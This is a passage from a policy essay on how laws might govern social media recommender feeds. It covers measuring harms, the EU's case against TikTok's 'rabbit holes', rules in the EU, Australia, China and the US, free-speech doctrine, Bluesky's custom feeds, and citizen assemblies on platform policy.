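More participants would not settle what to measure. In the Prosocial Ranking experiment, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed partly because they felt cooler towards their own. If someone rates her own party at 80 degrees and the other at 20, the gap shrinks by 1.5 degrees whether her rating of the other party rises to 21.5 or her rating of her own falls to 78.5. A legislature that wanted less hostility might not count the fall in her own party's rating as a success.

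People's own accounts of a harm can also differ from experimental results. Teenagers told Facebook's researchers that counts of "likes" made them anxious, but when the company hid the counts in a trial called Project Daisy, its measures of overall well-being didn't change. The counts may have been harmless, or the measures may have been too broad to detect a specific anxiety. According to Stray's slides, a law on outcomes would have to standardise what to measure and how, how to establish cause, how to separate the algorithm's effect from users' own behaviour, and what level counts as bad. Each kind of platform would need its own standards, since a good result for a music service differs from one for a news feed.

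### From individuals to a society

The experiments by Piccardi, Stray and their colleagues, like the earlier ones on Facebook and Instagram, changed only some users' feeds, so they can't show how the posts themselves would change if a rule applied to everyone.

Suppose the new ranking directly lowers each user's hostility by 1.5 degrees. Calmer users then write calmer posts, and each degree of improvement brings another 0.4. The total effect is 1.5 + 0.6 + 0.24 and so on, which adds up to 2.5 degrees. But creators might instead find new ways to provoke people that the software doesn't detect, raising hostility by 0.4 degrees for each degree of improvement. The total is then 1.5 − 0.6 + 0.24 and so on, or about 1.1 degrees. An experiment on a small sample gives 1.5 in both cases.

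Stray and colleagues expect the full effect to be larger than the one they measured, partly because they couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. They also cite research in which less polarised users liked and shared less polarising content. Their expectation is plausible, but creators make fake civic posts and add "BREAKING" labels for money, which is a reason to doubt it.

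A platform could learn more by introducing a rule in some countries before others. Everyone in those countries would get the new feed, so creators who write for them would have a reason to adapt. Facebook's 2020 change to how it boosted civic and health posts began in only a few countries, so the method is practical. But there are few countries to compare, and each has its own elections, scandals and wars. If hostility fell in three countries with the new rule and rose in three without it, the cause might be the rule or the timing of elections.

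### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, preliminarily found that TikTok's main feed breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission alleges in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends. This can harm people's mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission objects to how TikTok assessed the risk and to what it did about it.

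Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials chose legal videos that don't break TikTok's rules because they wanted to examine the effect of repetition. The investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists, and obtained internal documents. They concluded that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed don't work, that refreshing it helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while.

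TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The company can respond to the evidence before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its annual revenue. The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time, give more weight to what users say they want and make the controls easier to reach. Milli and colleagues' third timeline suggests that following users' stated wishes would make a feed less angry, but their study did not cover sad videos, and someone in distress may ask for more of them.

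The two sides may also disagree about what counts as a working button. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok's mobile app, cautions that even a detectable change may fall short of what users expect. If pressing "not interested" cuts sad videos from 40 in every hundred to 35, TikTok can truthfully say that the button has an effect, while a user who wanted the videos gone would be right to say it failed.

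TikTok had already described the risk in its 2025 report to regulators, under the name "Concentrated Content". Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the report rates this risk only as part of a broad category that also includes extended use and dangerous challenges. TikTok rated the category's severity as medium-high and its probability as likely, which gave a medium-high risk before safeguards and a medium risk after them.

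TikTok supported the lower rating by citing its removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its safeguard against repetition, which it calls dispersion, applies to videos that the rules allow, so TikTok could remove every forbidden video and still show someone a hundred permitted ones about loneliness. Isola adds that the report doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok tolerates, and that it measures user controls by how many people use them rather than by their effects.

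In an invented example, two people each watch 100 permitted videos, of which 20 are about sadness.

| | Sad videos spread evenly | Sad videos all together |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 0 | 0 |
| Share of sad videos | 20% | 20% |
| Longest unbroken run | 1 | 20 |

Only the last row distinguishes the two feeds. Isola argues that a safeguard should be judged by whether it reduces how often, and for how long, people receive a series of videos whose harm comes from repetition. A regulator could therefore require platforms to report, for each user, the share of videos on listed themes and the longest run of such videos, and look at the worst-affected users as well as the average. If 990 teenagers get one sad video in every hundred and ten teenagers get 60, the average is about 1.6 in every hundred, which would seem harmless on its own.

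Those figures still wouldn't separate TikTok's contribution from the users' own. Some people search for sad videos, and some recommendations aren't personalised. *AutoLike* (2025) cites an analysis of TikTok data in which only 30% to 50% were. The method that Hosseinmardi and colleagues used on YouTube would help. Auditors could have test accounts watch 60 sad videos and then switch to cooking videos, and count how many recommendations it takes for the share of sad videos to fall to what a new account gets. The longer it takes, the more it would suggest that long runs of sad videos come from the feed rather than from users who keep watching them.

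TikTok could compare users with and without the safeguard. Martin recounts a Bloomberg report that the company had withheld such protections from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His death shows how serious the harm to people left without the safeguard could be, though it doesn't show what the safeguard would have done for him. A test of whether dispersion shortens runs of sad videos would need far fewer users. If the safeguard works well, a few thousand consenting adults should be enough to detect a difference within weeks. Finding out whether shorter runs improve people's mental health would take longer and need more people.

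### When platforms aim at the measure

A number that tracks something well often stops doing so once people gain by changing the number, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Engagement is an example. Twitter's own tests found that people spent more time on the ranked timeline, but participants in a study by Milli and colleagues valued its political tweets less.

A public target could fail in the same way. If the law allowed no more than three sad videos in a row, a platform could comply by inserting a dance clip after every third one, and 75% of the feed would still be sad. The platform could also train its software to recognise fewer videos as sad, which would improve every figure.

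Commission officials told journalists that their testing methods had to remain secret so that platforms couldn't game them. Their worry is reasonable, because Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. A platform that could identify the Commission's test accounts could give them an unusually varied feed. But TikTok also has a right to check and challenge the evidence, which is difficult if it doesn't know how the Commission produced it, and a company that wants to comply needs to know what to fix.

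A regulator could publish what it measures but keep secret which accounts it uses and when. That would protect the test accounts, but it wouldn't stop the trick with the dance clips. To stop that, the regulator would need to measure the share of sad videos and the delay after a user switches topics, as well as the longest run, and have its own staff classify a random sample of videos. A platform could still try to satisfy every measure without helping anyone, but showing fewer sad videos might be cheaper.

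## What existing and proposed laws specify

Laws on recommender systems usually specify something that a company can change by itself and an official can check. Most legislators have not set outcomes, which avoids the problem of measuring them. A legislature worried that teenagers watch videos late into the night, for example, could choose among five kinds of rule.

| What the law fixes | A rule about late-night viewing | Could a platform comply while teenagers watch as late as before? |
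|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish how the feed picks the next video | Yes |
| User option | Offer a switch that stops videos from playing automatically | Yes, if teenagers leave it alone |
| Banned feature | No automatic play after midnight | Yes, if they press "play" |
| Duty to reduce risk | Assess the feed's effect on sleep and take reasonable steps to reduce the harm | Yes, if reasonable steps don't work |
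| Result | Teenagers average no more than ten minutes after midnight | No |

### Disclosure, choice and risk in the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, combines several of these. Article 27 requires all but the smallest platforms to state in their terms and conditions the main criteria that determine what their recommenders show, and why some count for more than others. If they offer several rankings, they must let users switch between them from the screen where the ranked items appear. But the article doesn't require a second ranking or rule out any criterion. A company that gave replies eight times the weight of likes could probably comply by explaining that replies count for much more, without publishing the number.

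Article 38 also requires "very large" platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. The company still picks the default and designs the alternative. TikTok's alternative, for example, shows videos that are popular locally and worldwide. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over this requirement, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to stop returning Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app. Meta appealed.

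Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act deal with outcomes. At least once a year, very large platforms must assess the systemic risks that their services create or worsen, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, children and people's mental health. They must consider how their recommenders contribute to these risks, then adopt measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". Article 35 lists some possible measures, such as changing the recommender, but the company chooses which to use.

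Many of these risks are effects on individuals or society, and the articles set no acceptable level for any of them. Suppose a platform finds that its worst-affected users get 20 sad videos in a row, and a new safeguard cuts that to 12. The word "effective" implies that a safeguard with no result would fail, but it doesn't settle whether 12 is low enough. The European Commission must judge whether it is, and the EU's courts can overrule the Commission.

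The Commission used this discretion in February 2026, nine months before its finding on TikTok's "rabbit holes". It preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached the act, and objected to infinite scroll, automatic play, push notifications and the recommender. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Commission thought infinite scroll could put people into "autopilot mode" and suggested that TikTok change its app. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

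Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the act "makes platforms responsible for the effects they can have on their users". In this case, though, the Commission addressed those effects by objecting to particular features. If its view prevails, a loose duty to reduce risk will nearly amount to a ban on infinite scroll for one company.

### "Addictive design" in two European proposals

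The Commission now wants legislation that names such features. It proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026 and the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November, and both still need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the term "addictive design" had never before appeared in the operative provisions (those that create legal duties) of an EU legislative text.

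Article 9 of the KIDS Act would forbid companies to design or run social media and video platforms in ways meant or likely to make minors use them compulsively or excessively. The features named include autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that draw minors back, rewards for posting, and schemes that make users return regularly or lose a benefit (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). The Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on protecting minors in 2025, and the act would make some of that advice binding. Platforms would have to apply the rules to every user they had not established to be an adult, including adults who refused an age check.

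The same proposal specifies an unusually exact outcome. *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026) reports that children aged 13 and 14 could use social media only through a "mini account" set up by a parent, and that services would have to cap their screen time at an hour a day. A platform can enforce this numerical limit on behaviour without anyone's cooperation by closing the app after 60 minutes, just as it can keep views of a topic below a ceiling. But if the cap applies to each service separately, a 14-year-old with three apps could still spend three hours a day on them. The cap also doesn't guarantee any effect on her sleep.

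For adults, Article 17 of the Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would make services let users disable features that Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Digital Fairness Act* as "designed, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage compulsive use". *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) lists endless scrolling, automatic play, daily streaks and misleading push notifications as examples. The Commission could add other features later without a new law.

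Consumer law usually concerns purchases, but most social media feeds are free, so the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act needs a wider definition of a commercial decision. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the act treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Under this definition, a company that gets someone to scroll for another half hour has influenced a transactional decision, even though she has bought nothing. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, and companies would have only 12 months to adapt after the act entered into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

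Much of the criticism concerns the default. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) reports in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission considered making companies switch such features off for everyone until users turned them on. It rejected the idea partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Among consultation respondents who supported action on addictive design, 58% preferred an opt-in, although the respondents were not a random sample.

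Virkkunen's reason was that many adults like some of these features, such as streaks that encourage them to exercise or practise a language. That argument doesn't obviously extend to endless scrolling, and the law could set a different default for each feature. The default matters because many people leave settings alone, as most participants in the study of X had done. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, expects the switches to become another round of cookie banners.

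Both proposals define addictive design by a feature's likely effect on people. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television. A legislature can restrict a feature that keeps people awake without deciding that they are ill, but a definition based on "excessive" use does need a baseline for comparison.

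One option is to measure excess use against how long the user intended to stay. Someone who plans to spend 20 minutes on an app and stays for an hour has 40 minutes of excess use. A company could ask a sample of users how long they plan to stay, turn off autoplay for a random half of them, and check whether that half has less excess use. A novel might also keep readers up later than they intended, but its publisher doesn't revise it every night to find the version that keeps them up longest.

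### Australia's choice of feed and duty of care

Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, and it takes effect in a year. The act includes a choice of feed, called "My Feed, My Way". Under the September draft, described in *My Feed, My Way* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), platforms would have to notify new and existing users and let them choose a default feed, either one that includes posts recommended by the algorithm or one that shows only the friends and creators they follow. The final law requires an easy-to-find switch that turns off algorithmic feeds, according to *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026). If platforms have to provide only the switch, the final law is weaker than the draft, because users who aren't prompted to choose can carry on with whatever the company set.

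In either form, this part of the act requires platforms to give users an option but does not specify the outcome. A platform would comply whether nine in ten users kept the recommended feed or only one in ten did. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese presented this as a virtue, saying, "This is not about giving government control, it is about giving people control."

The duty of care is more demanding because it requires platforms to find and reduce foreseeable risks before people get hurt, including the risks of addictive design such as endless scroll and popularity meters. The draft also listed content from which platforms must protect under-18s, such as posts that encourage eating disorders or promote hostile ideas about women. Parliament tightened the definition of content that promotes hatred of women, and communications minister Anika Wells said it targets material that pushes violence and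 harassment at children, not opinions about feminism. Most of these harms are to individuals, and a recommender would have to distinguish, millions of times a day, the posts that cause them from lawful argument.

The government proposed a maximum penalty of A$109 million. To get the bill through the Senate, it accepted amendments from the Greens that raised the maximum to 5% of a company's global revenue. For a company with revenue of A$100 billion, that would be A$5 billion, about 46 times the original maximum. The Greens also won a right for individuals and groups to sue platforms that breach the duty. Someone who sues over a child's eating disorder will presumably have to show what the feed contributed to it, which is much harder than showing that a switch was missing.

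ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reports that the US ambassador, David Brat, thought "vaguely defined 'harms'" and large penalties would push platforms to censor lawful speech. Opposition leader Angus Taylor has promised to repeal the act if his party wins the 2028 election. Brat's concern is plausible, because a company that faces a fine of billions and doesn't know what counts as harm has a reason to demote any post that might qualify, including posts by people describing their recovery from an eating disorder. An exact target would reduce the uncertainty, but legislators would have to justify the number.

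### China's rules on what to promote

China's rules come nearest to prescribing what a recommender shows. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued provisions on algorithmic recommendation that took effect on 1 March 2022. Some resemble European law. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations and may not build models that lead users into addiction. But companies must also uphold "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", a phrase for uplifting content that fits the Communist Party's message. They must present such content in prominent places such as the first screen, trending searches and pop-up windows. Services that can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the state.

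These duties concern exposure, which a platform can provide without its users' help because it controls the first screen. But the provisions don't set a share of views, so companies have to work out what officials will accept, and officials can change what they accept without amending the text.

The state has had less success controlling what happens after people see a post. In November 2024 the same agency began a three-month campaign against addictive recommendations and "information cocoons", its term for feeds that keep showing people more of the same, although the 2022 provisions had already addressed both problems. Weak enforcement may be part of the explanation, but the government also can't decide how long people scroll or what interests them, even though it can put a post on every first screen.

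China's example also shows that a government can specify an outcome without choosing it democratically. Officials there decide what counts as "positive energy", voters cannot remove them, and the feed helps determine what the public learns about them. A democracy could use a similar technique, and perhaps much the same software, to reserve the first screen for local news. But citizens could argue about the rule in public, critics could appear beside the favoured reports, and a new parliament could repeal it.

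### American limits on feeds for minors

California and New York passed laws in 2024 that prohibit platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Both define it, roughly, as a feed that selects or ranks posts based on information about the user or the user's device. A feed of accounts the minor has chosen to follow is generally still lawful.

The European proposals define addictive design by its likely effect, whereas these laws define an addictive feed by its inputs. Officials can check inputs without measuring whether anyone uses the feed compulsively, but the definition is a poor match for the ordinary meaning of "addictive". It could cover a short personalised list of chess lessons, yet it would allow an endless feed of the country's most shocking clips if everyone were shown the same one.

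New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises its rules, and her office proposed a draft in September 2025. California's law has been in court since 2024, when NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, sued on the grounds that it violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to block the law's limit on personalised feeds. It reasoned that some personalised feeds might express a company's message and others might not, so NetChoice had not shown that the limit was invalid for all of them.

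The court did side with NetChoice against a requirement to hide "like" counts from minors by default, which it regarded as a restriction on particular content. That November, Meta, Google and TikTok brought their own cases against California's law. From January 2027, the law also requires platforms to work out which users are minors, instead of acting only when they know a user is a minor.

Other drafters have tried to write laws that will withstand such challenges. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, offers states a model bill based on a design code for children's services that Vermont enacted in 2025. The bill prohibits specific design practices and makes companies liable for their own design choices, not for what users post.

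On 29 June 2026, the US House of Representatives passed a bill also called the KIDS Act. Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* reports that it combines parts of 14 other proposals and met immediate objections from senators and civil liberties groups. The bill would limit "design features that result in compulsive usage", according to the Office of Rep. Guthrie's *H.R. 7757, The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act*. This wording is closer to the European definition than to California's because officials would need evidence that a feature results in compulsive usage.

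### When a ranking counts as speech

The fifth premise of the argument against guaranteed outcomes is that a free society may not dictate what users read and what creators make. American companies also claim that the ranking itself is their speech. The leading case, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms could remove or demote posts. Both states believed that platforms discriminated against conservatives. The Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not examined the full range of services the laws might cover.

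But Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion also said platforms make "expressive choices" when they use their own standards to select and order posts. The Court had ruled in 1974 that Florida could not force newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised. Kagan applied similar reasoning to feeds and wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance "its own vision of ideological balance".

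This reasoning would probably defeat an American law that gave each party's supporters a fixed share of political views. A law can still restrict protected speech if it has a strong enough reason and restricts no more than it needs to. A minimum share for local news might have better prospects. In 1997 the Court upheld a requirement that cable companies carry local television stations, because it was meant to preserve free broadcasting rather than change the balance of opinions.

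Kagan left open how to treat feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company expresses anything if its algorithm simply shows each user what it predicts they will like. Few feeds work only this way. X's feed, for example, also depends on weights, discounts and filters that people at the company chose. A court could treat the whole feed as X's speech because of those choices, or consider only the part that a particular law would change.

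Lower courts have had to decide cases without an answer. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after TikTok recommended a "blackout challenge" to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it. Section 230, a federal law, normally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The appeals court let the case proceed because it regarded the recommendations as TikTok's "own first-party speech", which Section 230 doesn't protect. It also noted that TikTok's feed used information such as age as well as the user's behaviour, and so differed from the feeds that Kagan had set aside.

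On this reasoning, a company that claims its ranking as speech gains a defence against regulation but loses some of its immunity from lawsuits. A New York appeals court took a different view in July 2025, in a case about the 2022 racist mass shooting in Buffalo. It held that Section 230 protected the platforms' recommendations, and that the First Amendment would protect them instead if they were the platforms' own speech. The judges acknowledged that the platforms would win either way.

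### Whether companies should have a right to their ranking

A court can recognise a right without showing that it is morally justified. In *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, Brown (2026) answers an argument by West, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi that moderation conveys a company's values while recommendation only predicts what users will do. Brown replies that people can make predictions for expressive reasons. Suppose an executive chooses a ranking that favours posts liked by people who usually disagree with each other, because she thinks polarisation is bad for democracy. Her decision expresses a view as clearly as a ban on hate speech would.

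Brown suggests that ranking purely for engagement may be expressive too. In his example, a local editor prints only articles that readers find engaging, because the editor thinks people who work all day deserve a good time. This is an editorial choice, even though it doesn't favour any opinion.

The comparison with the editor is less convincing than the one with the executive. Newspaper readers all see the same edition and can tell what sort of paper it is, but a TikTok user has a feed nobody else sees, and she can't tell whether a video is there because of the company's values, her own history or what similar users watched. Few people would recognise a message in the order of their videos. This matters because, as Brown notes in another context, American courts have traditionally protected conduct as expression only if it is meant to convey a message that an audience would recognise.

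If a company expresses something through its ranking, it is more likely to do so through the aim it chooses than through the position of each post. A law that dictated the aim, for example by making every platform favour posts that unite opponents, would then restrict the company's speech considerably. A law that required the company to offer a second feed would restrict its speech much less, because the company could keep its own ranking and recommend it to everyone.

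There are also reasons to be suspicious of corporate speech rights. Brown points out that companies have used the First Amendment to defend selling patients' prescription records and refusing to display the full price of airline tickets. Platform users also want to be heard, and Brown argues that demoting a post until hardly anyone can find it frustrates its author much as removing it would, so a platform that does this needs a justification. The objection is weaker when a post reaches few people because the model predicts little interest in it, since other users are free to ignore it.

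Some people value free speech because it helps them find the truth, think for themselves or govern themselves. If engagement ranking obstructs those goals, they have another reason to regulate it, because a company's freedom to use it becomes harder to defend by appealing to them. But the measured effects on partisan hostility are small, and a government that can adjust feeds to reduce hostility could also adjust them to stay in power. Brown would therefore rather use measures such as antitrust law or public grants to create more forums with different algorithms than let the state control which recommender a platform uses.

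The risk of abuse is a strong reason not to let ministers control a recommender's ranking weights, but it applies less to some laws on outcomes than to others. A minister who could privately order X to demote posts about a strike would have a dangerous power, while a published limit on how long a 14-year-old can use an app gives the minister far less room to favour one side.

The fifth premise therefore protects users and creators against commands, but doesn't by itself give companies a right to rank as they like. American courts have partly recognised such a right, which makes targets for political exposure especially difficult to impose in the US. EU law also protects companies' freedom to express themselves and conduct a business, but it allows proportionate limits that protect other people's rights, so a similar target would not necessarily fail in the EU.

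### The laws that set an outcome

Article 27's disclosures, the alternative feeds in the EU and Australia, the proposed off switch for adults, and the limits on personalised feeds in California and New York don't set outcomes. Other laws do set outcomes, but some specify them more exactly than others.

| Law | Outcome | How exact it is |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Effects on individuals and society, such as harm to mental health or elections | No level; the company assesses the risk and the Commission reviews its work |
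| Australia's duty of care, from late 2027 | Mainly foreseeable harm to individuals | No general level; the regulator and courts judge whether the company did enough |
| China's 2022 provisions | Exposure of approved content | Prominent positions but no share of views; officials judge |
| Canada's Online Streaming Act | Exposure of Canadian programming | The regulator is still deciding what services must do |
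| EU KIDS Act (proposed) | Time that 13- and 14-year-olds spend on a service | At most one hour a day |

The only number in the table is a maximum that a company can enforce by closing an app. For outcomes that depend more on users and creators, legislators have named a harm or a kind of content and left others to decide how much is too much or too little. In the EU and Australia, companies decide first, then regulators and eventually judges. Voters elect the legislators who pass these laws but have much less say over the level of risk that a platform finally has to meet.

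## Whether each user or the public should choose

Suppose a country wants to limit how many sad videos a feed may show in a row. It could set the limit in at least four ways.

| Method | Who decides | Who has to accept the result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer choice | Each user | That user |
| Government command | A minister or official | Everyone |
| Consultation | The company, after asking people what they think | Everyone on the platform |
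| Democratic choice | Citizens with an equal say, or representatives they can remove | Everyone, including those who lost the vote |

Politicians and companies often describe consumer choice and consultation as if they were democratic. Anthony Albanese, for example, said that Australia's choice of feed gives people control, but each person controls only her own feed, not what her neighbours see. A minister's command can be democratic to the extent that voters can find out about it, argue against it and remove the minister. A parliament can also decide democratically to leave a matter to each user, as most do with novels and music. The dispute is therefore about which decisions to leave to users and which to make together.

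### The case for middleware

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama makes the best-known case for letting users control their own feeds. His proposal grew out of a Stanford working group, according to Tech Policy Press' *Scholars Reckon with Democracy and Social Media*. It would let users of a large platform have independent software, called middleware, rank and filter its posts. Hogg and DiResta (2025), in *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*, add that people should be able to combine providers. A parent might use a family-friendly filter from one company and a news ranking from a civil rights group.

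Fukuyama's main concern is the power of one large company to affect a whole country's debate by deciding what to promote. Handing that decision to a government would only transfer the power. If many middleware services competed, each would have less influence. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* acknowledges that some would spread fake news on purpose. Fukuyama accepts this because he doesn't think the power to remove falsehoods from public debate is "safe for anyone to deploy". Middleware is also consistent with the premise that a free society may not dictate what people read and make, because nobody has to choose one aim for every feed.

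### Custom feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky, a platform for short posts that resembles X, has offered something close to this since 2023. Anyone can build a "custom feed", and any user can pin it to the app's menu. *Paper Skygest* (2026) explains that when a user opens the feed, Bluesky sends her identifier to the feed's server, which returns a ranked list of posts. Bluesky (2026) reports that it grew from 25.9 million to 41.4 million users during 2025.

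Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, analysed 88,302 custom feeds on Bluesky and interviewed 24 people who make them. Bluesky doesn't reveal who has pinned a feed, so the researchers counted the people who had "liked" it as subscribers. By this measure, 49,069 feeds had at least one subscriber. The median among those was three, and 121 had more than 1,000. Most feeds simply collect posts that contain certain words or hashtags.

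The most liked custom feed, For You, is more ambitious. It finds people who liked the same posts as the user and shows her what else they have liked recently. A hobbyist known as Spacecowboy runs it on a gaming computer in a living room, and writes in *Serving the For You Feed* that about 72,000 people open it each day and that it costs about $30 a month to run. Around a million people like something on Bluesky on a typical day, and Spacecowboy estimates that the same computer could serve them all with a slightly cruder method.

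A good feed can therefore be cheap, at least where posts and likes are public, as they are on Bluesky. A company that ranked Facebook posts would need access to things people had shared only with friends, and each additional company with this data could leak it.

Bluesky's own Discover feed also has an advantage over custom feeds because it draws on clicks and views that outside developers mostly can't see, although Bluesky has begun to share more of this data with them. Seven of the creators whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed wanted Bluesky to do more to help people find custom feeds, and one said that new users have no idea such feeds exist. Most creators rely on a few free tools. SkyFeed, the largest, hosted 85% of all custom feeds in 2024. Its developer announced in March 2026 that the tool was struggling, and thousands of feeds could disappear if it closed.

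Users can leave a custom feed but have no vote on how it works. The creator of one academic feed, for example, keeps posts about Israel bombing hospitals because they are medically relevant, even though some readers might take offence. A newspaper editor makes similar decisions, and few people would object as long as readers have alternatives. Zhou and colleagues also observe that the popularity of For You brings back the personalised ranking that custom feeds were meant to let users escape. But if users prefer that ranking, a defender of individual choice has no reason to complain, and users can still switch to a competitor without losing the people they follow.

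### What private choices leave unsettled

A person's choice of feed can affect people who had no part in it. In an invented example, 101 people each choose between a calm feed and a lively one. Whatever the others do, a person is better off by 1 if she picks the lively feed, but it leads her to write angrier replies, which make each of the other 100 people worse off by 0.02. If everyone picks it, each person gains 1 from her own feed and loses 2 from the others' replies. They would all be better off if everyone had the calm feed, but nobody can bring that about by changing only her own settings.

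People who enjoy a highly personalised feed could still vote for less personalisation. In *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, the political theorist Ugur Aytac suggests that they might support it once they think about the issue as citizens, just as a smoker may want to go on smoking and still support a smoking ban.

Nobody knows how large these effects on others are. The experiments on hostility between parties found small changes, and no experiment changed the feed for everyone. The subject also matters. Boutilier and colleagues see no problem if one group of users hears only electro-house and another only indie folk, but they think it may matter if large groups never encounter each other's views on civic questions. Many competing filters could make that separation worse. Tech Policy Press' *Progress Toward Re-Architecting Social Media to Serve Society* reports that Fukuyama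 accepted this risk when the researcher Kate Starbird discussed it.

Individual controls may also fail to help the people in most danger, who are unlikely to choose a calm feed. Aviv Ovadya, who works on democratic methods for governing technology, argues in the Belfer Center's *Towards Platform Democracy* that those most likely to fall into extremism or depression often look for communities that encourage it.

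Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), objects that laws based on off switches leave people to protect themselves from features that companies design, test and profit from. People who are exhausted, lonely or short of money may find a feed hardest to resist when they most need to change it. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban ten deceptive designs, including fake notifications, and Domínguez de Olazábal asks why the EU is so reluctant to ban some addictive features too. Badly made switches could also weaken support for the law, as irritation with cookie banners became an argument against privacy rules.

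Middleware would reduce this work, because a user could pick one service she trusts instead of adjusting a dozen settings. But she would still have to find that service, and most people leave feed settings alone. Someone therefore has to choose a default for them, which is a collective choice even if a company makes it.

### Panels chosen by lot

Facebook once let all its users vote on its policies. In December 2012 it asked roughly a billion people to vote on changes that included ending such votes. Nearly nine in ten voters opposed the changes, but the result would have been binding only if 30% of users had voted. About 670,000 did, less than 0.1%, so Facebook was free to adopt the changes and did.

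Ovadya's "platform democracy" avoids low turnout by asking a few people to do much more. The people form a mini-public, a group that organisers choose by lot to learn about a question, deliberate and recommend an answer. Ash Center (2024) gives a typical size of 40 to 500 people, who receive pay for their time. Ovadya describes how Facebook could use one to decide which political advertisements to allow in the United States:

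1. Facebook sets the question and gives an independent organisation a fixed sum to run the assembly.
2. It says in advance what it will do with the result. It might promise to adopt any recommendation that wins over 70% of the vote, and to explain itself if it rejects one that wins over 50%.
3. Users sign up, perhaps along with non-users whom the decision affects. The organisers draw about 100 of them by lot so that the group resembles the population.
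4. Members spend one to three weekends learning from experts, campaigners, politicians and the company.
5. They spend at least another weekend discussing proposals in small groups, and then vote.
6. Facebook carries out the recommendations or explains why it won't, as it promised.

The whole process could take less than three months. Ovadya cites assemblies that considered abortion in Ireland and nuclear power in South Korea as evidence that ordinary people can handle hard questions. One weakness is that people who sign up to discuss political advertising probably care more about it than people who don't. Organisers can match the panel to the population by age, sex and region, but that won't correct for interest in the subject. Inviting people at random and paying them well would help more.

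### What happened in Meta's forums

Meta has run the largest trials on platform policy. In 2022 Meta and BIT, a consultancy that applies behavioural research to public policy, held three online assemblies with just over 250 Facebook users from five countries. Participants discussed misleading posts about climate change that make no claim fact-checkers can disprove. The most popular recommendation was to give users more information, for instance through labels. Participants generally opposed ranking such posts lower because they thought it would reduce discussion.

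Participants had thought this preference through, but they weren't fully informed. BIT acknowledges that it didn't tell them how well each option was likely to work, and some had trouble distinguishing misleading posts from false ones. If labels have little effect, the assemblies chose a method that people across the political spectrum could accept but that might not solve the problem.

That December, more than 6,300 people from 32 countries spent a weekend discussing bullying in virtual-reality spaces. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll* reports that, after deliberation, support for making spaces with repeated bullying less visible rose from 53% to 63%, while support for removing members-only spaces with repeated bullying reached only 43%. The share of factual questions that participants answered correctly also rose by about ten percentage points.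 The forum shows that a very large, multilingual panel is practical, and that its members change their minds about visibility as well as bans.

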